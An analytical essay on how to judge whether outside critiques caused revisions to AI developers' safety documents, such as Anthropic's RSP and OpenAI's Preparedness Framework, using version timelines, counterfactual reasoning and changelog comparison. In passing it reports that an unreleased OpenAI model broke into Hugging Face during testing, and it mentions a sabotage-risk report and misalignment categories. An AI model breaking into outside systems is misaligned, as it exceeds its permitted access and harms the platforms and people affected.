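# Attributing changes in AI developers' safety documents to specific outside critiques

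## Safety documents, their critics, and what it means for a critique to cause a change

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on the severe risks those models might pose. These policies describe how a company will test for dangers like help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and which protections it will put in place if a test finds such a danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had such a policy in December 2025. The term *safety document* covers these policies and the risk reports that some companies publish alongside them.

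AI developers often revise their safety documents. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Between versions, people outside the company publish objections and recommendations, and the next version may contain something a critic asked for. It is then easy to make an *attribution claim*, which is the statement that a named outside critique caused a named revision, in whole or in part. These claims are hard to check because only the company could know what it would have written without the critique, and even the company may well not know.

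### The three policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) is the oldest of these documents. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Its core is a table of capability thresholds, such as an AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. For each threshold, the table lists the protections Anthropic plans for itself and the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses how dangerous its models are and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit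 Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what it changed in a changelog.

Critics tend to go through the RSP clause by clause. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped what many readers had taken for a promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund called their first reaction "rather negative" and their later one more positive. They objected that Anthropic had to submit its Risk Reports to independent review only under narrow conditions, so for the time being it would be "grading its own homework". They suggested that the company commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, and that it require board sign-off before deploying models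 above a certain level of capability. Such concrete suggestions make influence easier to trace, because readers can check the next version for each one.

OpenAI's equivalent is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. According to the announcement of that version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

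Those rules cover releasing models, and the announcement has none for approving changes to the framework itself. OpenAI did set such rules for a related document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under them, any of several senior officers or the Safety Advisory Group may propose an update. The legal department oversees the process, material updates go before a board committee and the board of the Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI publishes the changes with their justifications within 30 days. But those rules apply only to that document, so they don't show who approved a change in the Preparedness Framework.

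Version 2 had a mixed reception. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter ailabwatch judged it clearly better than its predecessor but still "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to OpenAI's removal of mass persuasion from the risks the framework covers. He put the company's argument for the removal to its own model, o3, whose response called it "strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune the day after the release, also featured the removal in its headline.

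Google DeepMind built its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. There are separate sets of levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. On its safety page, Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework, from May 2024 to April 2026, and commits to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". It does not say there who approves a new version or why any version replaced the previous one, so outsiders have little evidence for tracing a change to its cause.

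Outsiders can respond to a document like this by comparing it with others. METR quotes its clauses next to those of the other eleven companies, which makes gaps visible even though METR doesn't object to them. A reader will notice, for instance, that Google DeepMind's version 3.0 covers harmful manipulation and that OpenAI's version 2 has no matching category. An attribution claim requires a datable objection or recommendation, so the comparison alone doesn't count as an outside critique. Someone who uses it to tell OpenAI that it should put persuasion back is making such a critique.

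### Who relies on attribution claims

Attribution matters to funders, among others, because a foundation that pays people to scrutinise AI companies wants to know whether the scrutiny changed anything. If it credits a polished public report that no drafter opened, it will fund more such reports, and the group whose plain private memo caused the change may run out of money. Deciding that critique never works is about as harmful, because the foundation will then stop funding critiques that do work.

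Critics need the same knowledge to decide whether to publish, write privately to the drafters, brief a reporter, or take the argument to a legislature. Each policy goes through only a handful of major revisions, so critics have few cases to learn from, and misreading one can set an organisation's habits for years.

The stakes are larger for policymakers. The case for passing a law is weaker if companies improve their voluntary policies when outsiders point out faults than if they change them only in response to laws and accidents. So a critic's false claim of influence can end up as evidence in a debate about regulation that has nothing to do with that critic.

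Developers also have an interest in crediting outsiders, since doing so is easy and makes a company look responsive. OpenAI thanked "external researchers" for their help with version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has credited unnamed "readers" with prompting clarifications to the RSP. These statements may well be true, but a company that credits outsiders too freely can hide other reasons for a change, such as an employee having argued for it for two years or the change suiting the company anyway.

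Attributing a change to a critic does not necessarily give the critic credit. If a critic shows that a promise is vague, the developer may delete the promise, and opponents of the deletion can then fairly say that the critic helped cause it.

### Five things a critique might have caused

"The critique changed the policy" can mean at least five things, and people who argue about influence often have different ones in mind.

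A critique can be the reason a revision happened at all. Anthropic issued version 3.1 of the RSP 37 days after version 3.0, and explained on its update page that "readers noted" two places where the language could be clearer (Anthropic, 2026). Without those readers, there might have been no new version that April. This is usually the least interesting effect, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their policies as living documents that they expect to keep updating, and a critic deserves little credit for prompting a revision that was coming anyway.

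Or the critique may have determined only when the change happened. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that two events had prompted the rewrite: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and an upcoming model called Astra seemed to be near the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's own statement of that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, opens with the same two developments. A framework that old was due for a rewrite at some point, so the events may have determined little besides the date. Similarly, a critique that appears while a developer is already drafting a revision can bring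 the change forward by half a year without affecting its wording.

Pressure on a clause can cause a revision without determining which way the clause changes, so direction is a separate effect. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Part of its remedy was to lengthen the interval to six months, reasoning that rushed testing is worse. If an outside critic had noticed the delay first and objected publicly, the objection might well have caused the same revision, which is the opposite of what the critic would have wanted.

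A developer can also move in the direction critics wanted without adopting a measure they proposed. Williams and Freund wanted more independent review of Risk Reports, and in version 3.2 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request it. Williams and Freund had not proposed that arrangement, so they could claim at most to have influenced the direction of the change.

A critique is most likely to leave a recognisable trace in a document's exact wording. In version 3.0, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated AI research partly by whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single ...". This could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. A critic who had already published an objection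 to that ambiguity would have a good claim to have influenced the new wording, but almost none to have influenced the underlying policy, which Anthropic says did not change significantly.

Finally, a critique may change only a company's public explanation. For example, thezvi quotes OpenAI's stated reason for leaving persuasion out of its framework, which is that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". If earlier complaints led OpenAI to write that sentence, they produced a justification, but persuasion stayed out of the framework. Company announcements and staff posts contain many passages that respond to objections. Critics can easily mistake such a passage for success, particularly when the company is courteous, because the company wrote it in response to them, even though it isn't in the policy.

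### The counterfactual test

For all five effects, the *counterfactual* is what the document would have said, and when, if the critic had said nothing. The critique made a difference if the text would otherwise have been different or come later.

Let D(t) be the text in force on day t, and let D₀(t) be the text that would have been in force that day if the critic had said nothing and everyone else had reacted to that silence. The critique made a difference if D(t) and D₀(t) differ on at least one day. A critique that brought an inevitable change forward by six months therefore made a difference, because the two texts differ during those months. A critique that altered only the announcement of a policy made a difference if D is the announcement but not if D is the policy, so anyone making a claim has to say which document it concerns.

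The clause about everyone else's reaction matters when a second critic has the same objection ready but holds it back because the first has already made it. Without the first critique, the second critic would have published the objection, the drafters would have read it, and the company would have made the same change in the same month. By the test, then, the first critic made no difference to the text, even though that critic did all the work and the other published nothing. This is the correct result for a test that measures how the document differs from what it would have been, though it would be unfair as a judgment of merit.

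Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because no one can observe D₀. An investigator has to infer it from drafts, dates, testimony and the company's other motives.

### When two causes are each enough

The test runs into trouble when either of two critiques would have been enough to cause the change. In an invented example, a developer called Northgate requires safety tests before it releases a model to the public, but not for models that only its own staff use. In March a university lab and a retired regulator independently write to point out the gap. Either letter alone would have persuaded Northgate's drafters. In May Northgate adds a sentence that extends the tests to internal use.

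| Does the lab write? | Does the retired regulator write? | Does Northgate add the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |

Either letter alone, the lab's or the regulator's, would have led Northgate to add the sentence. Removing just one would therefore have made no difference, but without any letters Northgate would have left the gap open. This is *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes are each enough to produce the revision. Real cases are probably common, since a dozen people may raise the same objection in the same fortnight when a company drops a well-known commitment.

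Applying the test to both letters together recovers part of the verdict. If neither had been sent, the text would have been different, so outside critique as a whole caused the change at Northgate. That may be what matters to a policymaker who wants to know whether companies listen to outsiders at all, but it doesn't help a funder choose between the lab and the regulator.

Now change one detail. Northgate's drafters ignore a lone complaint and act when they get two. In that case removing either letter blocks the sentence, and both critics can truthfully say that nothing would have happened without them. If each reports a complete success to its funder, the funders between them will count two revisions where there was one. (How to divide the credit into shares is a separate problem, with its own methods.)

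Evaluators of advocacy work run into both patterns, so they usually speak of *contribution* rather than sole causation. A critique contributed to a revision if it belonged to a set of causes that was sufficient for the revision but would not have been sufficient without the critique. Legal theorists call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In the first version of the example, the lab's letter and a team of receptive drafters form a sufficient set, and the drafters alone would have done nothing. So the lab contributed, and by the same reasoning so did the retired regulator. Both also contributed in the second version.

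The test for contribution can be too easy to meet. A third letter, as persuasive as the other two, might have gone to a mailbox that nobody at Northgate reads. It would have been enough to prompt the change if the right person had read it, but it contributed nothing because it never reached anyone who could act on it. The set of causes must therefore include only those that actually had an effect, and a claim of contribution needs evidence of how the critique reached someone who could act on it.

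A critic who says "we got this changed" without qualification is making the much stronger claim of sole causation. It implies that nobody inside the company was already working on the change, that no law required it, and that no one else had asked for it. All of that may occasionally be true, but few critics are in a position to know.

### How a critique reaches the drafter

In the simplest case, the influence is *direct*, meaning that the person drafting the document read the critique. Sometimes the company arranges for this. In the RSP, Anthropic commits to seeking feedback on its Risk Reports, usually from trusted outsiders as well as staff, and requires full external reviews to include recommendations for reducing risk. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and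 Transluce, assess the company's models and safeguards from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. These assessors still count as outside critics, since OpenAI doesn't employ them. Unlike the author of a newsletter, they can be fairly sure that somebody at the company will read what they write.

Influence is *indirect* when a critic's point reaches a developer through someone else, such as a regulator. When OpenAI's lawyers review the *Frontier Governance Framework*, they consider changes in law, regulatory guidance and industry best practice, any of which can include a critic's idea without naming the critic. Williams and Freund observe that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, so an idea could pass from a critic into one company's policy, then into a statute, and then into the policy of a competitor who had never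 heard of the critic.

Journalists also bring critiques to developers' attention. An executive who would never open a long blog post about persuasion risk might well see the headline in Fortune. If OpenAI had then restored the category, the reporters and the bloggers who wanted it back would both have deserved some credit, though the bloggers' share would have depended on whether the reporters got the point from them. The article appeared one day after the policy, so the reporters more likely found the point themselves.

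Critiques that reach a developer through its employees are the hardest to trace, because they leave the least evidence. An employee may read a critique and raise its argument in a meeting, where colleagues take it to be the employee's own idea. In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic attributed its latest rewrite of the automated research threshold to "further issues that have come up in discussion". It didn't say who took part in the discussion. They could have been outside critics, staff who had read those critics, or staff who had thought of the issues independently.

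People also move between outside groups and developers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of such policies. A critique is outside if the company did not employ the critic on the date it was made, so the same argument from Karnofsky would count as outside in 2023 but internal in 2026.

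A claim that a critique indirectly changed a safety document holds only if each step caused the next. A critic can plausibly claim influence if the critique led a reporter to run a story and the story led the company to add a clause. If the reporter would have run the same story anyway, the claim fails, however closely the new clause resembles what the critic asked for.

### A claim that someone could test

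"Our work shaped Anthropic's thinking on pausing" is a sentence nobody can check. A testable attribution claim names the critic, the text, its date, the passage that changed, the type of effect, the channel and the main rival explanation, meaning the likeliest other cause of the same revision. As a formula: *this critic, in this text of this date, caused this type of effect on this passage, by this channel, and the likeliest other cause is this one.*

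Version 3.1 of the RSP is a test case. Williams and Freund had written in a footnote that it was "unclear whether Anthropic would decide to pause" if it could not meet its own unilateral commitments. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Williams and Freund do not claim in their post that they caused this change. Anyone making that claim for them would have to fill in the following.

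| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Critic | Williams and Freund |
| Text | A footnote in their post on version 3.0 |
| Date | Between 24 February and 17 March 2026 |
| Passage changed | The statement, added in version 3.1, that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| Type of effect | Wording (Anthropic maintains that the same was already true under version 3.0) |
| Channel | Direct: someone drafting version 3.1 read the post |
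| Main rival | Other readers raised the same doubt, and that would have been enough |

The rival explanation is strong here. Anthropic credited unnamed "readers", and Williams and Freund themselves report that other people were unhappy about the pause commitment. But stating the claim this way at least makes clear what would count against it. If an internal draft from before the post went up already contained the new statement, the claim is false. If several other readers had sent Anthropic the same remark that month, and the drafters read them all, Williams and Freund still contributed, but they can't say that the sentence would not be there without them.

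## Reconstructing what changed and when

An attribution claim depends on an old text, a new text and a set of dates. The safest order is to collect every version of the document, compare the full texts, judge how much each edit matters, and only then date the critique and the company's drafting, approval and publication. Someone who starts with the dates will often find a critique and a new version a few weeks apart, and may never check whether the criticized passage changed.

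### Collecting every version

In this table, Anthropic's dates are when each version took effect, OpenAI's are the dates printed on the documents, and Google DeepMind's come from its safety page.

| Policy | Version | Date | Days since previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 |
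| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 |
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Beta | 18 December 2023 | – |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 |
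| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 |

Such a table goes out of date quickly, so the last row for each company needs its own check. Version 3.4 was still Anthropic's latest on 2 December 2026, and Google DeepMind listed 3.1 as its latest in July. OpenAI's current version is harder to identify because the company announced a rewrite in August without publishing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, declared Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability and still linked to the April 2025 framework.

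The "last updated" date on a web page is a poor guide to when a policy changed, because the page may also carry other news. Anthropic updated its RSP page in February 2026 to add a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and again in March to add a new policy on how staff can report violations, but the text of the RSP stayed the same both times.

Automated trackers can make the same mistake. On 11 August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that watches companies' policy pages, reported an update to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its comparison with a copy from 21 July showed one of eight sentences modified and none added or removed. The modified text was the "Keep reading" list of related articles, to which OpenAI had added a new piece about cyber defence. But ConductAtlas wrote in its summary that the framework "now leads with this cybersecurity-focused governance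 piece".

The cyber-themed "update" of 11 August was a false alarm. It concerned a framework other than the Preparedness Framework, and that framework hadn't changed. But anyone compiling a timeline could take it for OpenAI's first response to concerns about Astra, because it fell between 7 August, when the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and 18 August, when it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

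OpenAI publishes the governance framework as a PDF of about twenty pages, but the eight sentences that ConductAtlas compared come from the web page that links to it. A tracker that monitors only the web page will report changes unrelated to the document, and it will miss a real revision if the company replaces the PDF without changing the page. An investigator therefore has to download the PDF, keep dated copies, and compare them.

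### Comparing the full texts

When a company publishes a redline, readers can use it to reconstruct most of what changed. Anthropic has published redlines for version 2.2 and for every version since 3.1, but none for version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic has also promised to log what it changes, but the changelog entry for 3.0 is two sentences long and only links to the announcement, where the company discusses "some of the thinking behind the changes". To find out what changed in 3.0, the biggest revision in the policy's history, a reader therefore has to compare it with version 2.2 by hand.

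Records of even a short revision can be inconsistent. For version 3.1 of the RSP, Anthropic lists two main changes on its update page and three in the changelog. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, provides another check because it has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. That section's five headings include the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

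OpenAI attached a twelve-item changelog to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, compared the old and new frameworks and warned readers: "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete."

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included among its five key elements a continuous search for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk nobody had yet identified. Version 2 drops that element, as thezvi correctly pointed out and anyone can confirm by comparing the two documents. None of the twelve items covers its removal.

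OpenAI also changed its definition of the harm at issue. In the beta, a risk was catastrophic if it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or "lead to the severe harm or death of many individuals", and the definition explicitly included existential risk. Version 2 kept the dollar figure, replaced "many individuals" with thousands of people, and left out existential risk. The changelog has no entry for this either.

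Another unlisted edit made part of the definition of Critical cybersecurity capability easier to meet. Under the beta, a model met that part if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. In version 2, OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Sixteen months later, OpenAI's description of Astra, a model that can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", followed the newer wording. A model that could do this to many systems but not to all software would not have met that part of the 2023 definition. It might still have qualified by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, an alternative route that OpenAI barely changed. thezvi noticed that OpenAI had reworded the cyber thresholds but thought them "essentially unchanged", so careful readers can disagree about which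 edits are significant.

The changelog's omissions don't show that OpenAI was hiding unpopular changes. OpenAI introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it didn't claim the list was complete, and the list does contain the removal of persuasion and the lower priority given to safety drills. The list also leaves out an improvement. ailabwatch praised version 2 for prominently including risks from misaligned models used inside the company, where the old framework had "one extremely frustrating sentence on alignment", but the word "misalignment" doesn't appear in the changelog. A critic who had asked for that addition and checked only the changelog would have missed their apparent success.

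A changelog entry can also cover the right subject but omit the disputed change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that version 2 no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to test versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. The closest changelog entry is about giving "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's full capabilities, and it doesn't contain the word "fine-tuned". Anyone checking Adler's complaint therefore has to compare the testing sections of the two versions.

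Comparison software is of limited use when a company has reorganised a document this heavily, because it marks nearly all the old text as deleted and nearly all the new text as added. It is better to list each commitment in the old text and look for its successor, then trace each commitment in the new text back to the old. Searching for old terms isn't enough. In version 2, OpenAI split up the "model autonomy" category, keeping self-improvement as a tracked risk and making long-range autonomy and autonomous replication subjects for further research. A search of version 2 for "model autonomy" as a tracked risk would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had abandoned the whole category.

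### Judging how much an edit matters

An edit is *substantive* if the old and new texts would require different things of the company in at least one situation. It is *clarifying* if the old text had two reasonable readings and the new text has only one of them. Everything else, such as a corrected typo, is *cosmetic*. The size of the edit is irrelevant. Anthropic called version 2.2 of the RSP a "minor revision" because it amended a single footnote. The old footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers that a particular security standard had to stop, but the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders.

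The five changes in version 3.4 are useful examples to practise on. Anthropic used to require that all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted Risk Report, and now requires only that at least 200 employees can. This change is substantive, as is the new rule that a Risk Report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic also promised to disclose, in general terms, when it has redacted the public version of a report. This duty is new and therefore substantive on paper, but Anthropic notes that its previous report already met it, so a critic who asked for the disclosure may have gained a promise without any change in behaviour.

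The remaining two changes are harder to classify. Anthropic says it has clarified that several external reviewers may each read a different part of the unredacted report, provided that someone reads every part. This edit is a clarification if the old text already permitted that, but it relaxes a rule if the old text required one reviewer to read everything. The fifth change concerns the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic now makes clear that the threshold is not crossed if AI progress as a whole is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. It presents the edit as a better statement of what it always meant, which may be true, but anyone who had read the old threshold as covering that case would call the edit substantive. Both classifications depend on the wording of version 3.3, which is another reason to have the old text at hand.

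A company's description of its own changes can't replace this reconstruction. Item 11 of OpenAI's changelog begins with "Clarify", but it refers to a section under which OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. That permission is substantive, even though OpenAI must judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the competitor.

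### Dating the critique and the revision

The relevant date for a critique is when its author first made the point to anyone who could pass it on, which may be much earlier than the best-known version. In April 2025, thezvi wrote that he still stood by "essentially everything" in his analysis of the first Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had adopted one of his older suggestions in version 2, dating his critique by the later post would wrongly rule him out as the source.

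The dates of drafting are usually not public. An investigator can at best estimate a range from staff statements, leaked or published drafts, and references in the text to recent events. That range can be wide, since drafting can take a long time. Version 3.0 of the RSP, for example, took about a year to draft.

Approval comes between the last draft and publication. Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP. According to an appendix to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI handles changes to that document the same way it handles decisions on safeguards. Neither company's changelog has approval dates. The text may therefore have been final for some time before each publication, and outsiders can rarely tell how long.

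In one case, Anthropic sent its staff a revised policy on reporting violations of the RSP in February 2026 and published it on 24 March, at least 24 days later. If someone had published a complaint about Anthropic's reporting channels on 10 March, the complaint would have looked effective when a policy with more channels appeared two weeks later, even though that policy was already in use when the complaint was written.

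### What timing proves

Dates alone can only rule out a critique as the cause of a change, by showing that it reached nobody at the company until after the text was final. This requires knowing when the text became final, and the publication date gives only the latest possible date. A critique that appeared three days before a new version probably came too late to affect it, but a company can change a sentence in an afternoon, so the critique could still have prompted a small edit.

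The same reasoning applies to the decision to revise at all. When OpenAI announced its rewrite on 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as already in progress. A critic who speaks up after that day may influence the contents of the next version but not the decision to write one. Critics from earlier in 2026 are also hard to credit with that decision, because OpenAI had already written in version 2, published in April 2025, that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level before OpenAI completed the update.

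When the critique did come first, a short delay before the next version is weaker evidence of influence if the company revises often. Suppose a critique has no effect and appears on a random day. The chance that a new version follows within *w* days is the sum of min(*g*, *w*) divided by the sum of *g*, where *g* is the number of days between consecutive versions and both sums cover every such interval.

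The gaps between successive versions of the RSP from 3.0 to 3.4 were 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. A critique published on a random day in that period, whatever its subject, had a chance of (30 + 27 + 27 + 30) / 134, or about 85%, of being followed by a new version within 30 days. The equivalent figure is 90 / 700, or about 13%, for the Frontier Safety Framework, and about 6% for the Preparedness Framework, which has a single gap of 484 days.

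These figures limit how much evidence of influence a short gap can provide. Even if an effective critique always led to a new version within 30 days, seeing a new version in that time would multiply the odds of influence by at most 1 / 0.85, or roughly 1.2, for the RSP in early 2026, and by at most about 16 for the Preparedness Framework. These limits assume that critiques appear on random days, which real ones don't. Most come out just after a new version, when people are reading it, and some critics hear that a revision is coming and hurry to publish first. Their hurry produces short gaps without any influence, so the figure of 16 is too high.

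A new version is also not enough to support a critic's claim, which is about a particular passage. Some passages change often. Anthropic says it added or altered the threshold for automated AI research in versions 2.0, 2.1, 3.1 and 3.4, so almost anyone who has complained about that threshold can find a later edit to it. An edit to a clause that hadn't changed for two years would be much more informative.

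People are too quick to dismiss critiques published long before a revision. Version 3.0 took a year to draft, so a critique from the spring of 2025 could have shaped its structure, while one from January 2026 probably came too late to change more than the wording. The earlier critique may well be the better candidate, even though the later one looks stronger on a timeline.

Private contact can also make the public dates misleading. Companies sometimes show a draft to outsiders, who may object by email and publish the same objection weeks later, after the revised text is out. Such a critic may have caused the change even though the public critique came after it. The public critique might even be milder than the private one because the company had already fixed the worst problem.

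thezvi's post on version 2 has traces of such contact. In it he remarks "I have been informed this is a secondary backstop" about one threshold, and says of another passage that someone assured him it did not mean what he had first thought. So before he published, he had talked to somebody who knew, or claimed to know, what OpenAI intended. This is no evidence that he influenced the text, which was already public. It does show that the date on a blog post need not be the date on which a critic and a company first exchanged views, and that an investigator should ask critics for their emails before ruling them out.

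Private access can also produce the opposite error. Under the RSP, Anthropic gives external reviewers a Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. A reviewer who receives the report after the board does is reading a nearly final text. Early access of that kind sounds impressive but may leave little room to change anything.

### The reversal on Claude Fable 5

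A case from June 2026 offers about the strongest timing evidence there is for crediting critics with a change. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, which disclosed that the model operated under limits hidden from users. People objected, and within about two days Anthropic apologised and changed the arrangement, though it kept part of it.

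The RSP does not record this episode. No version took effect between 26 May and 8 July, and none of the five changes in version 3.4 concerns hidden limits. An investigator who collected only the main policies would have missed the episode, so the collection has to include system cards, saved on the day of release in case the company edits them.

There is a strong case that outside objections as a whole caused the reversal. Anthropic had only just settled on the arrangement and described it in public, so this was not an old clause due for revision. Any explanation that leaves out the critics needs another reason for Anthropic to abandon a new decision in those two days. Routine revision doesn't explain the timing, since even the quickest new version of the RSP came 27 days after its predecessor. Employees may have been arguing against the hidden limits all along and won the argument that week,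 but if they won because of the public reaction, the reaction was still a cause. The apology also supports this explanation, because an apology two days into a public row is much more likely to be a response to the row than to a mistake the company found by itself.

The most damaging alternative to this account is that Anthropic had already scheduled the correction. If an internal message from before the release set a date for ending the secrecy, the critics would have sped up the correction by a few days at most. The apology doesn't mention such a plan, which makes one less likely, because Anthropic would have had strong reason to mention it.

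None of this helps much in attributing the change to a particular critic. Everyone who objected did so within the same two days, so the order of events is useful for the group but hardly separates its members. Without any one post, the others would still have made the same complaint about the same disclosure. If Anthropic was reacting to the volume of criticism, it would have reacted the same way had there been one post fewer. This is overdetermination on a large scale, so a typical critic can claim at most to have contributed.

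The first person to notice the passage has a better claim than most to have caused the reversal, because they may have alerted all the others. But that claim is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic had published the passage in a document that many people read closely whenever a new model comes out. If the first reader had missed it, a second would probably have found it the same day, and the reversal would have come a few hours later.

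A critic who wants credit for more than adding to the backlash needs different evidence, such as a message to someone at Anthropic who then raised it with the people deciding, or an unusual proposal that the company adopted and nobody else had made. The part that Anthropic kept also helps, because some critics wanted the limits removed and others only wanted users to know about them, and a partial reversal can match one request more closely than the other. That narrows the field to critics who asked for what Anthropic did, but after two days of public argument there are probably still many of them.

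## Citations, acknowledgements and shared wording

Dates can rule out a critic as the source of a change, but they rarely identify who the source was. The text of a safety document sometimes does, because the company names its source or repeats a critic's words. This table ranks these kinds of textual evidence from strongest to weakest, by how well they support a particular critic's claim to have influenced the change.

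| Trace | What it supports | How it could appear without influence |
|---|---|---|
| The company names a critique and the edit it prompted | The critique reached the drafters and affected that passage | The company had already decided on the edit and credited a critic it liked |
| The company thanks a named critic but mentions no edit | The critic was in contact with the company | The company thanked everyone it consulted, including people whose advice it rejected |
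| The company credits an unnamed group with an edit | Somebody raised the point, though perhaps not this critic | Staff wanted the edit anyway, and crediting "readers" looked responsive |
| The company thanks outsiders in general | Some consultation probably took place | The company thanks outsiders in every announcement |
| The company credits nobody | Nothing by itself | This is the normal result when no outsider had any influence |

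The order depends somewhat on the question. A policymaker who only wants to know whether companies listen to outsiders learns more from an edit credited to unnamed readers than from thanks to a named critic, because thanks alone don't show that anything changed.

METR, then called ARC Evals, left a nearly complete trace of the strongest kind in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), its own proposal for such policies. In a footnote, METR explains that it edited one paragraph on 26 October 2023 because readers worried that the paragraph would seem to call these policies a good substitute for regulation. METR links to the original version but doesn't name the readers. No entry in the RSP's changelog gives this much information.

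A critique can also change a document without leaving any of these traces. A lawyer may advise against naming the critic who found a gap, because the credit would amount to admitting the gap existed. Some companies may not want to give a critic a bigger audience for the next complaint. Critics may also refuse to be thanked, because being thanked in a company's policy can make them appear to endorse it. These motives mostly suppress named credits. General thanks carry almost no risk for a company, so they are weak evidence that a particular critique had any influence.

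Many changelogs have no obvious place to name who suggested a change. On its web page, Anthropic credited "readers" for changes in version 3.1 of the RSP, but in the policy's own changelog it attributed one of those changes to "further discussion". Someone who read only the changelog would not know that readers had been involved.

### OpenAI's thanks and its footnotes

OpenAI ended its April 2025 announcement of the new Preparedness Framework by thanking "internal teams, external researchers and industry peers", without naming any of them or saying what they had contributed. The researchers may have rewritten a whole section or had all their suggestions rejected. A researcher claiming credit for an edit would need other evidence, such as an email with the proposed wording.

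In the framework itself, OpenAI was more specific, but only about competitors. It wrote that it had learned from outside consultations, external researchers' publications and other companies' updated frameworks. A footnote to that passage gives one example, saying that OpenAI's adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". "Parallels" is a cautious word, since two companies can do similar things without copying each other.

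OpenAI is less cautious in the next footnote, where it writes that its five new criteria for deciding which risks to track "were informed in part by Meta's recent Frontier AI Framework". This acknowledgement identifies both a source and an edit, so it would be at the top of the ranking if Meta had been criticising OpenAI, but Meta was only publishing its own policy.

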